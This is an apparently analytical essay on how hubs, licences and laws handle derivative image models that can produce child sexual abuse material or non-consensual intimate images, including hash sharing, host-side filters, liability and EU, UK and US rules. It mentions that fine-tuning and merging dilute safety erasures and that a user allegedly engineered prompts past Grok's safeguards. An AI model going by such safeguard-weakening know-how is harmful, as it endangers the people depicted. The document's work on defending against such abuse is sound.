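Identical files always produce the same hash, and with a modern 256-bit hash the chance that two different files share one is negligible. A hub can therefore recognise an exact copy of a removed model without running it or reading its description. Civitai keeps a hash list for its own site. Thorn maintains a shared one, limited to models verified as optimised for making child sexual abuse material. Invoke, which makes image-generation software, uses Thorn's list to block those models in its hosted service and its open-source program. Invoke doesn't collect data from the open-source version, so nobody knows how often the block works there.

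Wang and colleagues recommend that hubs share hashes of other prohibited models too. Their data suggest that this would find many copies. The aggregator stores few model files itself, and many of its links lead to a large general-purpose hub that does have content rules. The researchers traced 3,820 files on that hub to 942 repositories and only 424 accounts. About 80% of the repositories had no description or an empty one, so a moderator searching by text would find little, but comparing hashes doesn't require text.

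An exact hash of a model does not match a merge, a fine-tuned version or even the same weights saved in a different format. It also cannot identify a harmful model before someone has reported it. Hash sharing therefore lets other hubs apply one hub's decision, and its usefulness depends on whether that decision was right.

The comparison itself causes almost no errors for lawful users, but a mistaken entry in a shared list could remove someone's work from several hubs at once. Hubs have different rules on sexual content, so the list should give the reason for each entry and let each hub apply only the entries that match its rules. It would be sensible to add models of real people to Thorn's narrow list, because all seven hubs restrict them. When a maker wins an appeal, every hub that used the entry should receive the correction.

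### Reviewing descendants

After removing a checkpoint, a hub can trace its lineage to find modified versions that hash matching misses. It can look up models that list the checkpoint as a parent and compare the checkpoint's weights with those of other models in the same family. The hub should test these descendants before deciding whether to remove them, because a merge that is 10% the removed model may have none of the ability that led to the removal.

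Removing a model's derivatives without testing them could affect many people. Stable Diffusion 1.5 can produce child sexual abuse material, and Portnoff wrote in 2024 that Civitai would need to add safeguards to the model and its derivatives, or remove them, to meet its child safety commitments. But of the roughly 113,000 Civitai models from that generation, many are presumably used for harmless subjects such as landscapes and cartoon animals.

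A hub could feasibly test all the models. At 1,000 images per model and three seconds per image, testing would take one graphics card almost 11 years, but 100 cards could finish in about 39 days. The human checks would probably cost more than the computing. A hub could start with the most downloaded models.

Review by lineage is little help with a new adapter that depicts a private individual, because the adapter has an ordinary base, no prohibited ancestor and usually no base weights to compare. For these adapters, the hub relies on the maker's description, the example images and complaints from the person depicted. About 9% of the models in the eight-hub study had links from their makers to copies on other hubs, which moderators can follow when notifying those sites.

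### Payment pressure

Pressure from payment companies has changed moderation on more than one model hub. Civitai says in *From Regex to Real-Time* (2025) that its new moderation system let it implement, within hours, the content categories that these companies required. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* reports that Tensor.Art also "temporarily" restricted both pornographic and celebrity models.

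But the demand Civitai describes was to remove all adult content, including drawings of imaginary adults as well as images of real victims. An illustrator who makes lawful erotic art could lose their audience and income because of a rule meant for someone else. They can appeal to the hub, but the hub may be unable to change a condition set by its payment company.

The number of people buying Civitai's currency fell 53%, from 29,500 in April 2025 to 13,800 in September. Civitai attributes this to the loss of ordinary payment methods. The figure measures the effect on the business and its customers, and can't be used to estimate how much abuse the pressure prevented.

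Pressure from payment companies has little effect on a site that sells nothing or accepts only cryptocurrency. If Sogni's description of the adult site is right, Civitai eventually separated adult content from card payments instead of removing it. The strongest argument for this kind of pressure is the ban on models of real people, which led to at least 50,000 deletions. A payment company could have asked for that ban alone and spared most artists who make adult content.

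### Checks run by the host

When people generate images on a hub's servers, the hub can check every prompt and picture, even if the model has lost its safeguards. Civitai scans both, looks for the faces of celebrities and other known people, and uses Thorn's tools to detect child sexual abuse material. In 2024 it also equipped models on its generator with a single adapter merged from several of the erasing adapters that Lyu and colleagues designed. Portnoff noted that Civitai had not required similar protection for the models people could download.

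How much a check catches depends on its type. In Wang and colleagues' test, a prompt filter caught far more than Stable Diffusion's safety checker. A detector that recognises celebrities will miss most private individuals.

Checks run by the host can produce many false alarms, because prohibited images are usually a small share of the total. Civitai told Thorn that its detectors for minors and sexual content were 75 to 80% accurate. Suppose one image in 10,000 is abusive, and a detector catches 80% of abusive images and correctly passes 80% of the rest. In a million images, it would catch 80 of the 100 abusive ones and flag about 200,000 harmless ones. Requiring signs of both a minor and sexual content should reduce the false alarms considerably, and Civitai sends flagged images to human reviewers. Civitai reported 191 confirmed cases in about a year.

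Civitai told Thorn that it struggles to apply consistent rules to stylised and anime characters, whose ages can be unclear, and that it refers borderline cases to senior moderators. Artists who draw adults in these styles may therefore have lawful pictures blocked or delayed. Human review may also expose an artist's private work to strangers.

Invoke says that its prompt detector errs towards false positives and that it has found no case of the detector missing an abusive user. Finding no such cases is weak evidence of a low miss rate, because the company would not normally learn about the users it missed. Invoke reported all 3,302 prompts it detected to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. A system that reports people to outside authorities needs a careful check for false positives first, because a false report can harm a user far more than a blocked picture.

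### Leaving room for lawful work

Civitai's ban on models of real people also applies to someone who shares an adapter of their own face, or an actor who licenses their likeness to a studio. The company said in May 2025 that it was working with others on standards for verifying consent, which could allow such models back. A hub would need to confirm the person's identity and what they had agreed to, because consent to a portrait isn't consent to a sexual image. It would also need a way to withdraw the model if the person changed their mind, although downloaded copies would remain.

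If a hub deletes a model and its page, researchers can no longer check an earlier study's labels, trace the model's descendants or measure how many copies survive. Wagner and Cetinic's list made the count of re-uploaded models possible. Hubs could keep the hashes, upload dates, parent models and download totals for this kind of work without keeping the files public. They could also give vetted researchers access to the weights of models that are lawful to possess, so that a safety team can test how a derivative lost its safeguards without looking for a copy on a less careful site.

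## Assigning responsibility along the chain

A hub can remove a harmful derivative without deciding who was at fault for it, but courts and regulators have to decide. Several people who never dealt with each other may have contributed to one abusive image.

In the Alder example, suppose a small website runs the hobbyist's merge with no prompt filter or safety checker and lets visitors upload photographs. A visitor uploads a picture of a colleague, makes sexual images of her and posts them on a forum. Six parties had some part in this.

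| Party | What they knew | What they controlled | What they could have prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base developer | People would modify Alder, and version 1.0 lacked the erasure | The training data, the erasure, the licence and the warnings in the model card | Some later loss of safeguards, through testing and clear warnings |
| Fine-tuner (the illustrator) | She had trained on harmless watercolours | The files and description she uploaded | The missing checker, licence and version number |
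| Merger (the hobbyist) | The names of both parents, but perhaps not their safeguards | The choice of parents and their shares | The diluted erasure, if he had known to test for it |
| Hub | What the model's page said, until someone complained | The upload form and the download page | Further downloads from its own site |
| Hosted service | Visitors were uploading photographs of people | Prompts, outputs, accounts and logs | These images, with a working filter |
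| User | Whose photograph it was, and that she had not consented | The request and the forum post | All of the harm |

The user is the most to blame. The website is next because it was the last party able to stop the images, and a filter there could have worked regardless of which safeguards the model had lost. It may also have the only records that identify the user.

The illustrator and the hobbyist are harder to judge. Each probably weakened a safeguard, but neither meant to, and few people in their position would think to test for it. If the company didn't mention in its model card that fine-tuning or merging could affect the erasure, it is partly responsible for their mistakes.

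A paired test can help show whose change mattered. In an invented example, a tester runs the same 200 prompts for nude pictures of imaginary adults on each model. Alder 1.1 produces 4 such pictures, the watercolour model 30, the merge 110 and Alder 1.0 120. Most of the increase came from the merge. If Alder 1.1 had produced 110, the later changes would have made little difference, and the hobbyist could reasonably argue that the same misuse would have happened without him. These numbers are evidence of cause, but a court would still have to consider what each person ought to have known.

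A hub's duties depend partly on when it learns about a problem. *Moderating model marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2024) describes how Hugging Face handled a language model trained on posts from a notorious 4chan board. The company's chief executive first suggested keeping the model online with better warnings but without its browser demo or one-click deployment. Staff later blocked access completely. A hub therefore has options between doing nothing and deleting a file, and it can use them as soon as it receives a credible complaint.

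Gorwa and Veale also point out that a model can both contain content and be an open-ended tool. An adapter of a private individual's face is close to content, and its page often makes the subject obvious. The hobbyist's merge is much closer to a general tool, so it would be unfair to assume that the hub understood the risk from the page alone. But in August 2026 Bouchaud and Semenzin's organisation, AI Forensics, announced a prototype that automatically tests whether a hosted app can make non-consensual intimate imagery, and ran it on Hugging Face Spaces. If such tests prove accurate and affordable, a hub that doesn't use one will find it harder to argue that it couldn't have known about the risk.

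### How OpenRAIL terms pass to derivatives

Developers have tried to use licences to give everyone in the chain the same duties. Open Responsible AI Licenses (OpenRAIL) let people use, change and share a model but forbid certain uses. The developers of Stable Diffusion 1 used a version called CreativeML Open RAIL-M.

Paragraph 4(a) is the main clause for derivatives. Anyone who distributes the model or a derivative must include the use restrictions "as an enforceable provision" in the agreement with the next recipient. Distributors must also tell recipients about the restrictions, give them a copy of the licence and mark any changed files. They may add their own terms if they keep the restrictions.

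The licence defines derivatives to include fine-tuned models, merges and models trained on the original's outputs to imitate it. Its list of forbidden uses includes breaking the law, harming minors and harassing people. The list does not mention sexual images of adults made without consent, so a developer would have to rely on the broader terms about illegality and harassment.

If Alder had this licence, the illustrator should have attached it to her watercolour model. She left it out, so the hobbyist may never have seen the restrictions. The company could still accuse him of infringing its copyright, since she could not give him more rights than she had. But it is unsettled whether copyright protects model weights, and it is difficult to bring a contract claim against someone who never agreed to the contract.

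Companies can have trouble proving that even their direct customers agreed to their terms. In a suit over sexual deepfakes made with xAI's chatbot Grok, the plaintiffs argue that xAI produced no screenshot of either sign-up screen, according to KQED. One plaintiff opened an account in 2009, when the terms did not bind users to later revisions. KQED reports that courts are inconsistent on this question. The hobbyist, who is two steps away from Alder's developer and never signed up for anything, would have a stronger objection than these plaintiffs.

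### How often the licence changes

Laufer and colleagues compared the declared licences of models on Hugging Face with those of the models derived from them. The licences differed in 14.98% of 320,065 pairs, and the derivative's licence was usually less restrictive. For example, Google's Gemma licence restricts sexual content and requires distributors to pass on its terms, but derivatives that changed the licence most often used Apache 2.0 or MIT, which have no such terms.

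The researchers found an order for the 20 most common licences that fits 84% of the changes. This figure is not the share of changes that removed restrictions. The two OpenRAIL licences for Stable Diffusion come near the start, as expected, but a generic "openrail" label comes near the end, after MIT and Apache. A change from MIT to that label therefore fits the order even though it adds restrictions. The study supports a general drift towards looser terms but doesn't give an exact rate.

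The 15% is also not a rate for image models, because it covers models of every type on the hub, and text models are the most common. A changed label isn't always a breach, because the parent's owner may have given permission, or the child's page may repeat the original restrictions under a different label. Some of the 85% with matching labels may lack the notices or filters that the licence requires.

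Laufer et al. suggest that pressure towards openness outweighs the fear of enforcement. This is plausible because enforcing a licence down the chain takes a lot of work. The base developer has to notice the breach, prove that the model descends from its own, identify an uploader who may be anonymous, and decide that suing a hobbyist is worth the cost. The colleague in the example has the strongest reason to act, but she isn't a party to the licence and usually could not enforce it.

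Hubs can enforce license terms with less effort by removing models that lack them. Gorwa and Veale consider licensing a promising way for hubs to govern models, but describe moderation based on it as "potentially unsustainable". A hub would have to compare each derivative's terms with those of all its ancestors, and most models don't declare any ancestors.

### EU duties for people who modify a model

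Statutes do not depend on anyone accepting a licence. The EU's AI Act puts duties on the provider of a general-purpose AI model, and the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 explain when someone who modifies a model becomes a provider too. The usual sign is that

C_mod > C_base / 3

where C_mod is the computing used to train the modification and C_base is the computing used to train the original. If the person modifying the model cannot know or estimate C_base, they use a third of 10²³ operations instead, or a third of 10²⁵ for a model in the Act's highest-risk class. The guidelines are not binding on courts. They treat a text-to-image model as general-purpose if its developer used more than 10²³ operations to train it, so smaller image models may fall outside these duties entirely.

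Suppose that training Alder took 3 × 10²³ operations. The illustrator would become a provider only if her fine-tuning took more than 10²³. A good graphics card running at 5 × 10¹³ useful operations per second performs about 4.3 × 10¹⁸ a day, so she would need to train for 63 years. The hobbyist's merge involves no training, so its operation count is presumably almost zero.

A threshold based on the amount of computing used reasonably spares small developers from paperwork, but it is a poor way to identify changes that weaken safeguards. Fine-tuning on four photographs of a dog was enough to weaken one concept erasure, and a merge can halve the effectiveness of another in minutes. Almost all community derivatives fall below the threshold, including those that remove protections on purpose.

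Treating a person who modifies a model as a provider would add little protection for the colleague. A provider's ordinary duties concern technical documentation, copyright and a public summary of the training data, and none of them requires a model to refuse to generate sexual images. A person who modifies a model has these duties only for the modification, and providers of free and open-source models are exempt from most of the documentation duties. The duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

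### The EU ban on undressing tools

A separate EU rule, a 2026 amendment to the AI Act, has no computing threshold. It bans AI systems designed to make non-consensual intimate content or child sexual abuse material. The ban also covers systems that lack reasonable safeguards against producing such content, as Bouchaud and Semenzin explain. The European Parliament gave its final approval on 16 June, and the ban took effect on 2 December 2026 (Euronews, *UE : l’interdiction des IA de deepfakes sexuels entre en vigueur*, 2026).

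In the example, the website is the clearest target. It offers a complete system, accepts photographs of people and has no safeguards. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, and national authorities can take a product off the EU market, according to Euronews (2026). The ban also applies to companies outside the EU that serve people there, although collecting a fine from a small foreign site could be difficult.

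It is less clear whether the ban applies to the merged checkpoint on the hub. The ban concerns AI systems, which the AI Act distinguishes from models because they have further components, such as a user interface. A browser demo on a hub is easy to describe as a system, unlike a bare file of weights. The Act's rules on supplying a product cover commercial activity, so they may not apply to a hobbyist who uploads a file for free. An open-source licence does not by itself exempt a system from the Act's bans.

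Two criticisms of the ban concern this gap. The Next Web's *The EU is banning nudify apps* argues that banning one app leaves the underlying model available for the next. Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted and Ignored*, recommend that the ban cover the misuse of open-weight models and "gateway" sites, where a page about a particular person links to undressing tools. The ban is only days old, and courts may eventually read the requirement for reasonable safeguards broadly enough to include some hubs.

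The user may also fall outside the ban. Bouchaud and Semenzin describe it as targeting people who create the images as well as companies, but the AI Act's definition of a "deployer" excludes personal, non-professional use. A man at home who makes images of a colleague would more likely face national criminal law. A 2024 EU directive requires member states, by June 2027, to make it a crime to produce or alter such images and then make them public. That minimum does not cover someone who makes images and keeps them private.

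### The UK and US rules

The UK has taken a different approach by targeting the tools themselves. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 makes it an offence to make, adapt, possess or supply anything, including a program or electronic file, that someone made or adapted to create child sexual abuse images. The maximum sentence is five years in prison. Parliament has passed the Act, but individual offences can start later, so anyone relying on this one would need to check the Act's commencement provisions and regulations.

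This offence can apply to a checkpoint or adapter itself, even if nobody has yet used it to make an image, because it depends on what the tool was made or adapted for. A general base model isn't covered merely because someone could misuse it, and neither is the Alder merge. Since weights don't reliably show why someone trained a model, a prosecutor would probably need the training images, the maker's messages or the description on the hub. In November 2025 the government also proposed letting authorised bodies test models for this ability, which would solve a problem that has prevented direct safety research.

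In the US, the Take It Down Act of May 2025 made it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of an identifiable person without consent, including convincing computer-made ones. This ban took effect immediately. Since 19 May 2026, platforms for user-generated content have also had to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown or their representative, and make reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission enforces the removal duty.

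The colleague could use the Act to have the forum post removed, as well as an example image on a hub if the hub counts as a covered platform. She could not use it to have the merge taken down, because a model file is not an image. Shultz and colleagues report that new UK rules also require removal of images within 48 hours, while the EU has no fixed deadline.

| Rule | Image, model or service | Position in early December 2026 |
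|---|---|---|
| EU duties for general-purpose models | Model, above the computing thresholds | In force; older models have until August 2027 |
| EU ban on undressing tools | Service or other complete system; unclear for bare weights | In force since 2 December 2026 |
| UK offence for tools that make child abuse images | Model or other tool, if made or adapted for that purpose | Enacted; start date needs checking |
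| US Take It Down Act, crime of publishing | Image | In force since May 2025 |
| US Take It Down Act, 48-hour removal | Image on a covered platform | In force since May 2026 |

None of these five rules clearly applies to the illustrator or the hobbyist. That seems right for the illustrator, but it also means that someone who deliberately removes the safeguards from a model and uploads it for making images of adults may not be covered by any of them.

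### The class action against SpaceXAI and Stability AI

A lawsuit in California may show how far up the chain existing US law reaches. In March 2026, three plaintiffs from Tennessee sued xAI, which has since become SpaceXAI. Michigan Public's *Class action suit against AI makers over deepfake child sexual abuse material* (2026) reports that their lawyers added two more plaintiffs and a second defendant, Stability AI, in July. All five plaintiffs say that people they knew used AI to turn ordinary childhood photographs of them into sexual images.

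The allegations against the two companies are quite different. SpaceXAI ran the service that two of the plaintiffs say their abusers used. The complaint alleges that one man made about 7,000 images from a single photograph, and that the company sent the authorities one report that left out the abusive images and his IP address. Lieff Cabraser, one of the plaintiffs' law firms, also alleges that SpaceXAI ignored repeated requests from investigators. SpaceXAI did not respond to Michigan Public's request for comment.

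The accusation against Stability AI is closer to the Alder example. According to the complaint, the app on one abuser's phone relied on the company's image tools. The plaintiffs allege that Stability AI trained early models on a dataset known to contain child sexual abuse material, found that a version with stronger restrictions was unpopular, and removed those restrictions from the next release to gain users. Stability AI called any suggestion that safety is not a top priority "categorically wrong" and said it has robust safeguards.

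The history of Stable Diffusion supports parts of this account. Stability AI had released the early models before researchers reported the abuse material in LAION-5B, so it matters what the company knew and when. It did loosen its data filter in version 2.1, but the plaintiffs may mean SDXL, whose training data is undocumented. The lawsuit could force the company to disclose records that would settle this.

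The plaintiffs will also have to connect the company's choice to the images. They need to show which release the app used and whether its developer had fine-tuned or otherwise changed the model. If the developer added the ability to undress people, Stability AI can argue that stricter filtering would have made no difference. Creţu and colleagues' results on fine-tuning filtered models would support that argument. The plaintiffs could reply that stricter filtering would have made the developers' task harder, so fewer of them would have built such apps.

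The plaintiffs are suing under Masha's Law, which lets victims of certain child exploitation crimes claim damages, and under the Trafficking Victims Protection Act and state law. They propose one class for each company, covering everyone in the US whose real childhood images people used in this way. The accusations remain unproven. A court could reach different conclusions about a company that ran the service and one that only published a model.

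### The French referral concerning Hugging Face

At the end of July 2026, Sarah El Haïry, France's high commissioner for children, referred the hub Hugging Face to three authorities after AI Forensics published its test of image-editing Spaces, according to *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA* (Loupia, 2026). The authorities were the European Commission; Pharos, the police service that handles reports of illegal online content; and Arcom, the French media regulator.

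A referral asks an authority to investigate and is not a finding that anyone broke the law. AI Forensics says that its report makes no legal accusation against Hugging Face or the people who built the Spaces, and that it does not regard the hub as the source of the tools. The Next Web's article quotes the lead researcher but includes no reply from Hugging Face. It does report that defenders of open source argue that Hugging Face neither builds nor sells undressing tools, and that the reasoning for holding it responsible would also make GitHub or any cloud company responsible for what its users do.

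That defence is stronger for stored files than for Spaces. Hugging Face runs some Spaces on its own computers, so it supplies the processing power to generate the images and could check them, like the website in the example. A hub that only stores the hobbyist's merge never sees a prompt or an output. Treating both activities as "hosting" would set too low a standard for running Spaces or too high a standard for storing files.

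### The case for holding base developers liable

The best argument for upstream liability is that a few decisions by a base developer affect thousands of derivatives. Testing whether one release stays safe after ordinary fine-tuning costs far less than having every illustrator run such tests. The developer also has more expertise and is usually the only company in the chain that a victim can find and that could afford damages.

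Liability could also correct a bad incentive. Stable Diffusion 2 was safer in some respects but attracted far fewer users. A company that does not have to pay for the harm caused by abuse has a commercial reason to choose the less safe version, which is what the plaintiffs accuse Stability AI of doing. Version 2 may have been unpopular for several reasons, but a liability rule can be useful even if that accusation fails.

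Removing images afterwards also helps only some victims. Shultz and colleagues searched 200 websites for all 720 members of the European Parliament and found that 50, including 46 women, were depicted in or associated with deepfake pornography. Only eight had live manipulated images. Twenty-two were on gateway pages, which put an undressing tool beside the person's biography or portrait. A 48-hour removal rule does nothing about such a page until someone uses the tool and publishes the result. The researchers want hosts, app stores, payment companies and domain registrars to share responsibility. They propose a British-style "failure to prevent" rule, under which an organisation is liable for certain wrongs connected to its business unless it had reasonable procedures to prevent them.

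### The case against

The developer of a base model cannot control what happens after release, and even perfect data filtering doesn't stop someone willing to train the model further. If developers had to pay for every abusive image made with a derivative, their only safe choice would be to stop publishing weights. Illustrators, researchers and small companies would then lose useful tools because of what other people did.

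Closing the models would not end the abuse either. The allegations about the 7,000 images concern Grok, which SpaceXAI ran as its own service, so its weights were not the issue. One clear advantage of a closed service is that the company can see what its users ask for, and xAI has used that advantage in court. *xAI's first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the company sued a man it accuses of using Grok to make child sexual abuse material in breach of its terms. xAI says he engineered prompts to defeat its safeguards. The case is thought to be the first of its kind. xAI is also defending a claim in London about whether a developer is responsible for what its users make.

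The argument that users are responsible is correct, but it helps victims only when someone can identify the user. Alder's developer never sees a prompt, so it could not bring a case like xAI's. For images made on a home computer, there may be no company with any record.

Liability could also discourage honest documentation. A developer that publishes bad results from fine-tuning tests gives future plaintiffs evidence that it knew about the weakness, while one that runs no tests can say it didn't know. Any liability rule should therefore treat failing to test as worse than publishing a bad result.

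The most defensible version of upstream liability would cover only the developer's own conduct. Alder's company could be liable if it trained on material it knew to be illegal, made misleading claims about its safeguards, or skipped affordable tests of ordinary fine-tuning. It would not be liable merely because a stranger's merge produced an abusive image. This fits the "failure to prevent" approach and would leave the website with a much heavier duty because it handled the request. A hobbyist who deliberately removed a safeguard would be responsible for that choice, but the illustrator would not be liable for an accident she had no reason to expect.

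### What better records would have shown

All these judgements depend on knowing who did what. Researchers can recover parts of a model's lineage from its weights, but a court would prefer records made at the time. *Open source AI project* (Berkouk and Charles, 2025) describes work at the French data protection authority on tracing the genealogy of models and datasets on Hugging Face, prompted partly by questions about personal data. Lawmakers could go further and require lineage records or signed files, or impose particular duties on hosts.

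| Measure | What it would have established in the example | What it would have left unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory lineage records | The illustrator started from Alder 1.1; the hobbyist's other parent came from Alder 1.0 | Whether the entries are true, and whether the erasure still worked |
| Signed model files | Which key holder released each file, and that nobody had changed it since | The parents and safeguards, unless the signer lists them |
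| Duties on hosts | When the hub learned of the problem, and which account made the images on the website | What people did with copies at home |

A lineage record would need the exact release of each parent, the type of change, the proportion of each model in a merge and the hash of every file. The hub would have to keep the record even after a maker deletes the model's page. The hobbyist's record would then have shown immediately that half of his merge came from a model without the erasure. The games studio's entry, which gives "Alder" as the base of an adapter trained on the merge, would have listed the merge instead. People could still lie or make mistakes, so hubs would need to check some records against the weights.

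A maker signs a file by calculating its hash and processing the hash with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can then check who signed the file, and the check fails if even one weight has changed. The company's signature on Alder 1.1 would therefore not be valid for the watercolour model, and the illustrator would have to sign that model herself. This protects the company from being blamed for a file it didn't release. A signature doesn't show that a file is safe, however, and an anonymous person can sign with a key that nobody can connect to a name.

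Signatures are more useful when they also cover the lineage record. If a maker signs a statement that a model came from Alder 1.1 and lacks the checker, that would be hard to deny later. Keeping the record could take an honest maker little effort if training and merging software filled it in automatically, as some already does for the parent's name. Requiring a legal name would be a much greater burden, especially for artists who publish lawful erotic work under a pseudonym. A hub could verify the name privately and disclose it only under a court order.

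Of the three measures, duties on hosts would help the colleague most, because only they could have stopped the images. A rule could require any site that edits photographs of people to run a filter, keep short-term logs and respond to complaints. The content of a report also matters. The complaint against SpaceXAI alleges that investigators received a tip without the information they needed to find the man. Logs also contain private material from lawful users, so a rule should limit how long a site keeps them and who can see them.

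If lawmakers can adopt only one measure at first, duties on services that generate or edit images would prevent more harm than lineage records. Lineage records for hubs should come next, starting with the most downloaded checkpoints and merges, where one missing entry affects the most descendants. None of these measures would produce evidence about an adapter that someone trains and uses at home, so the police would have to rely on the person's devices and the images themselves.
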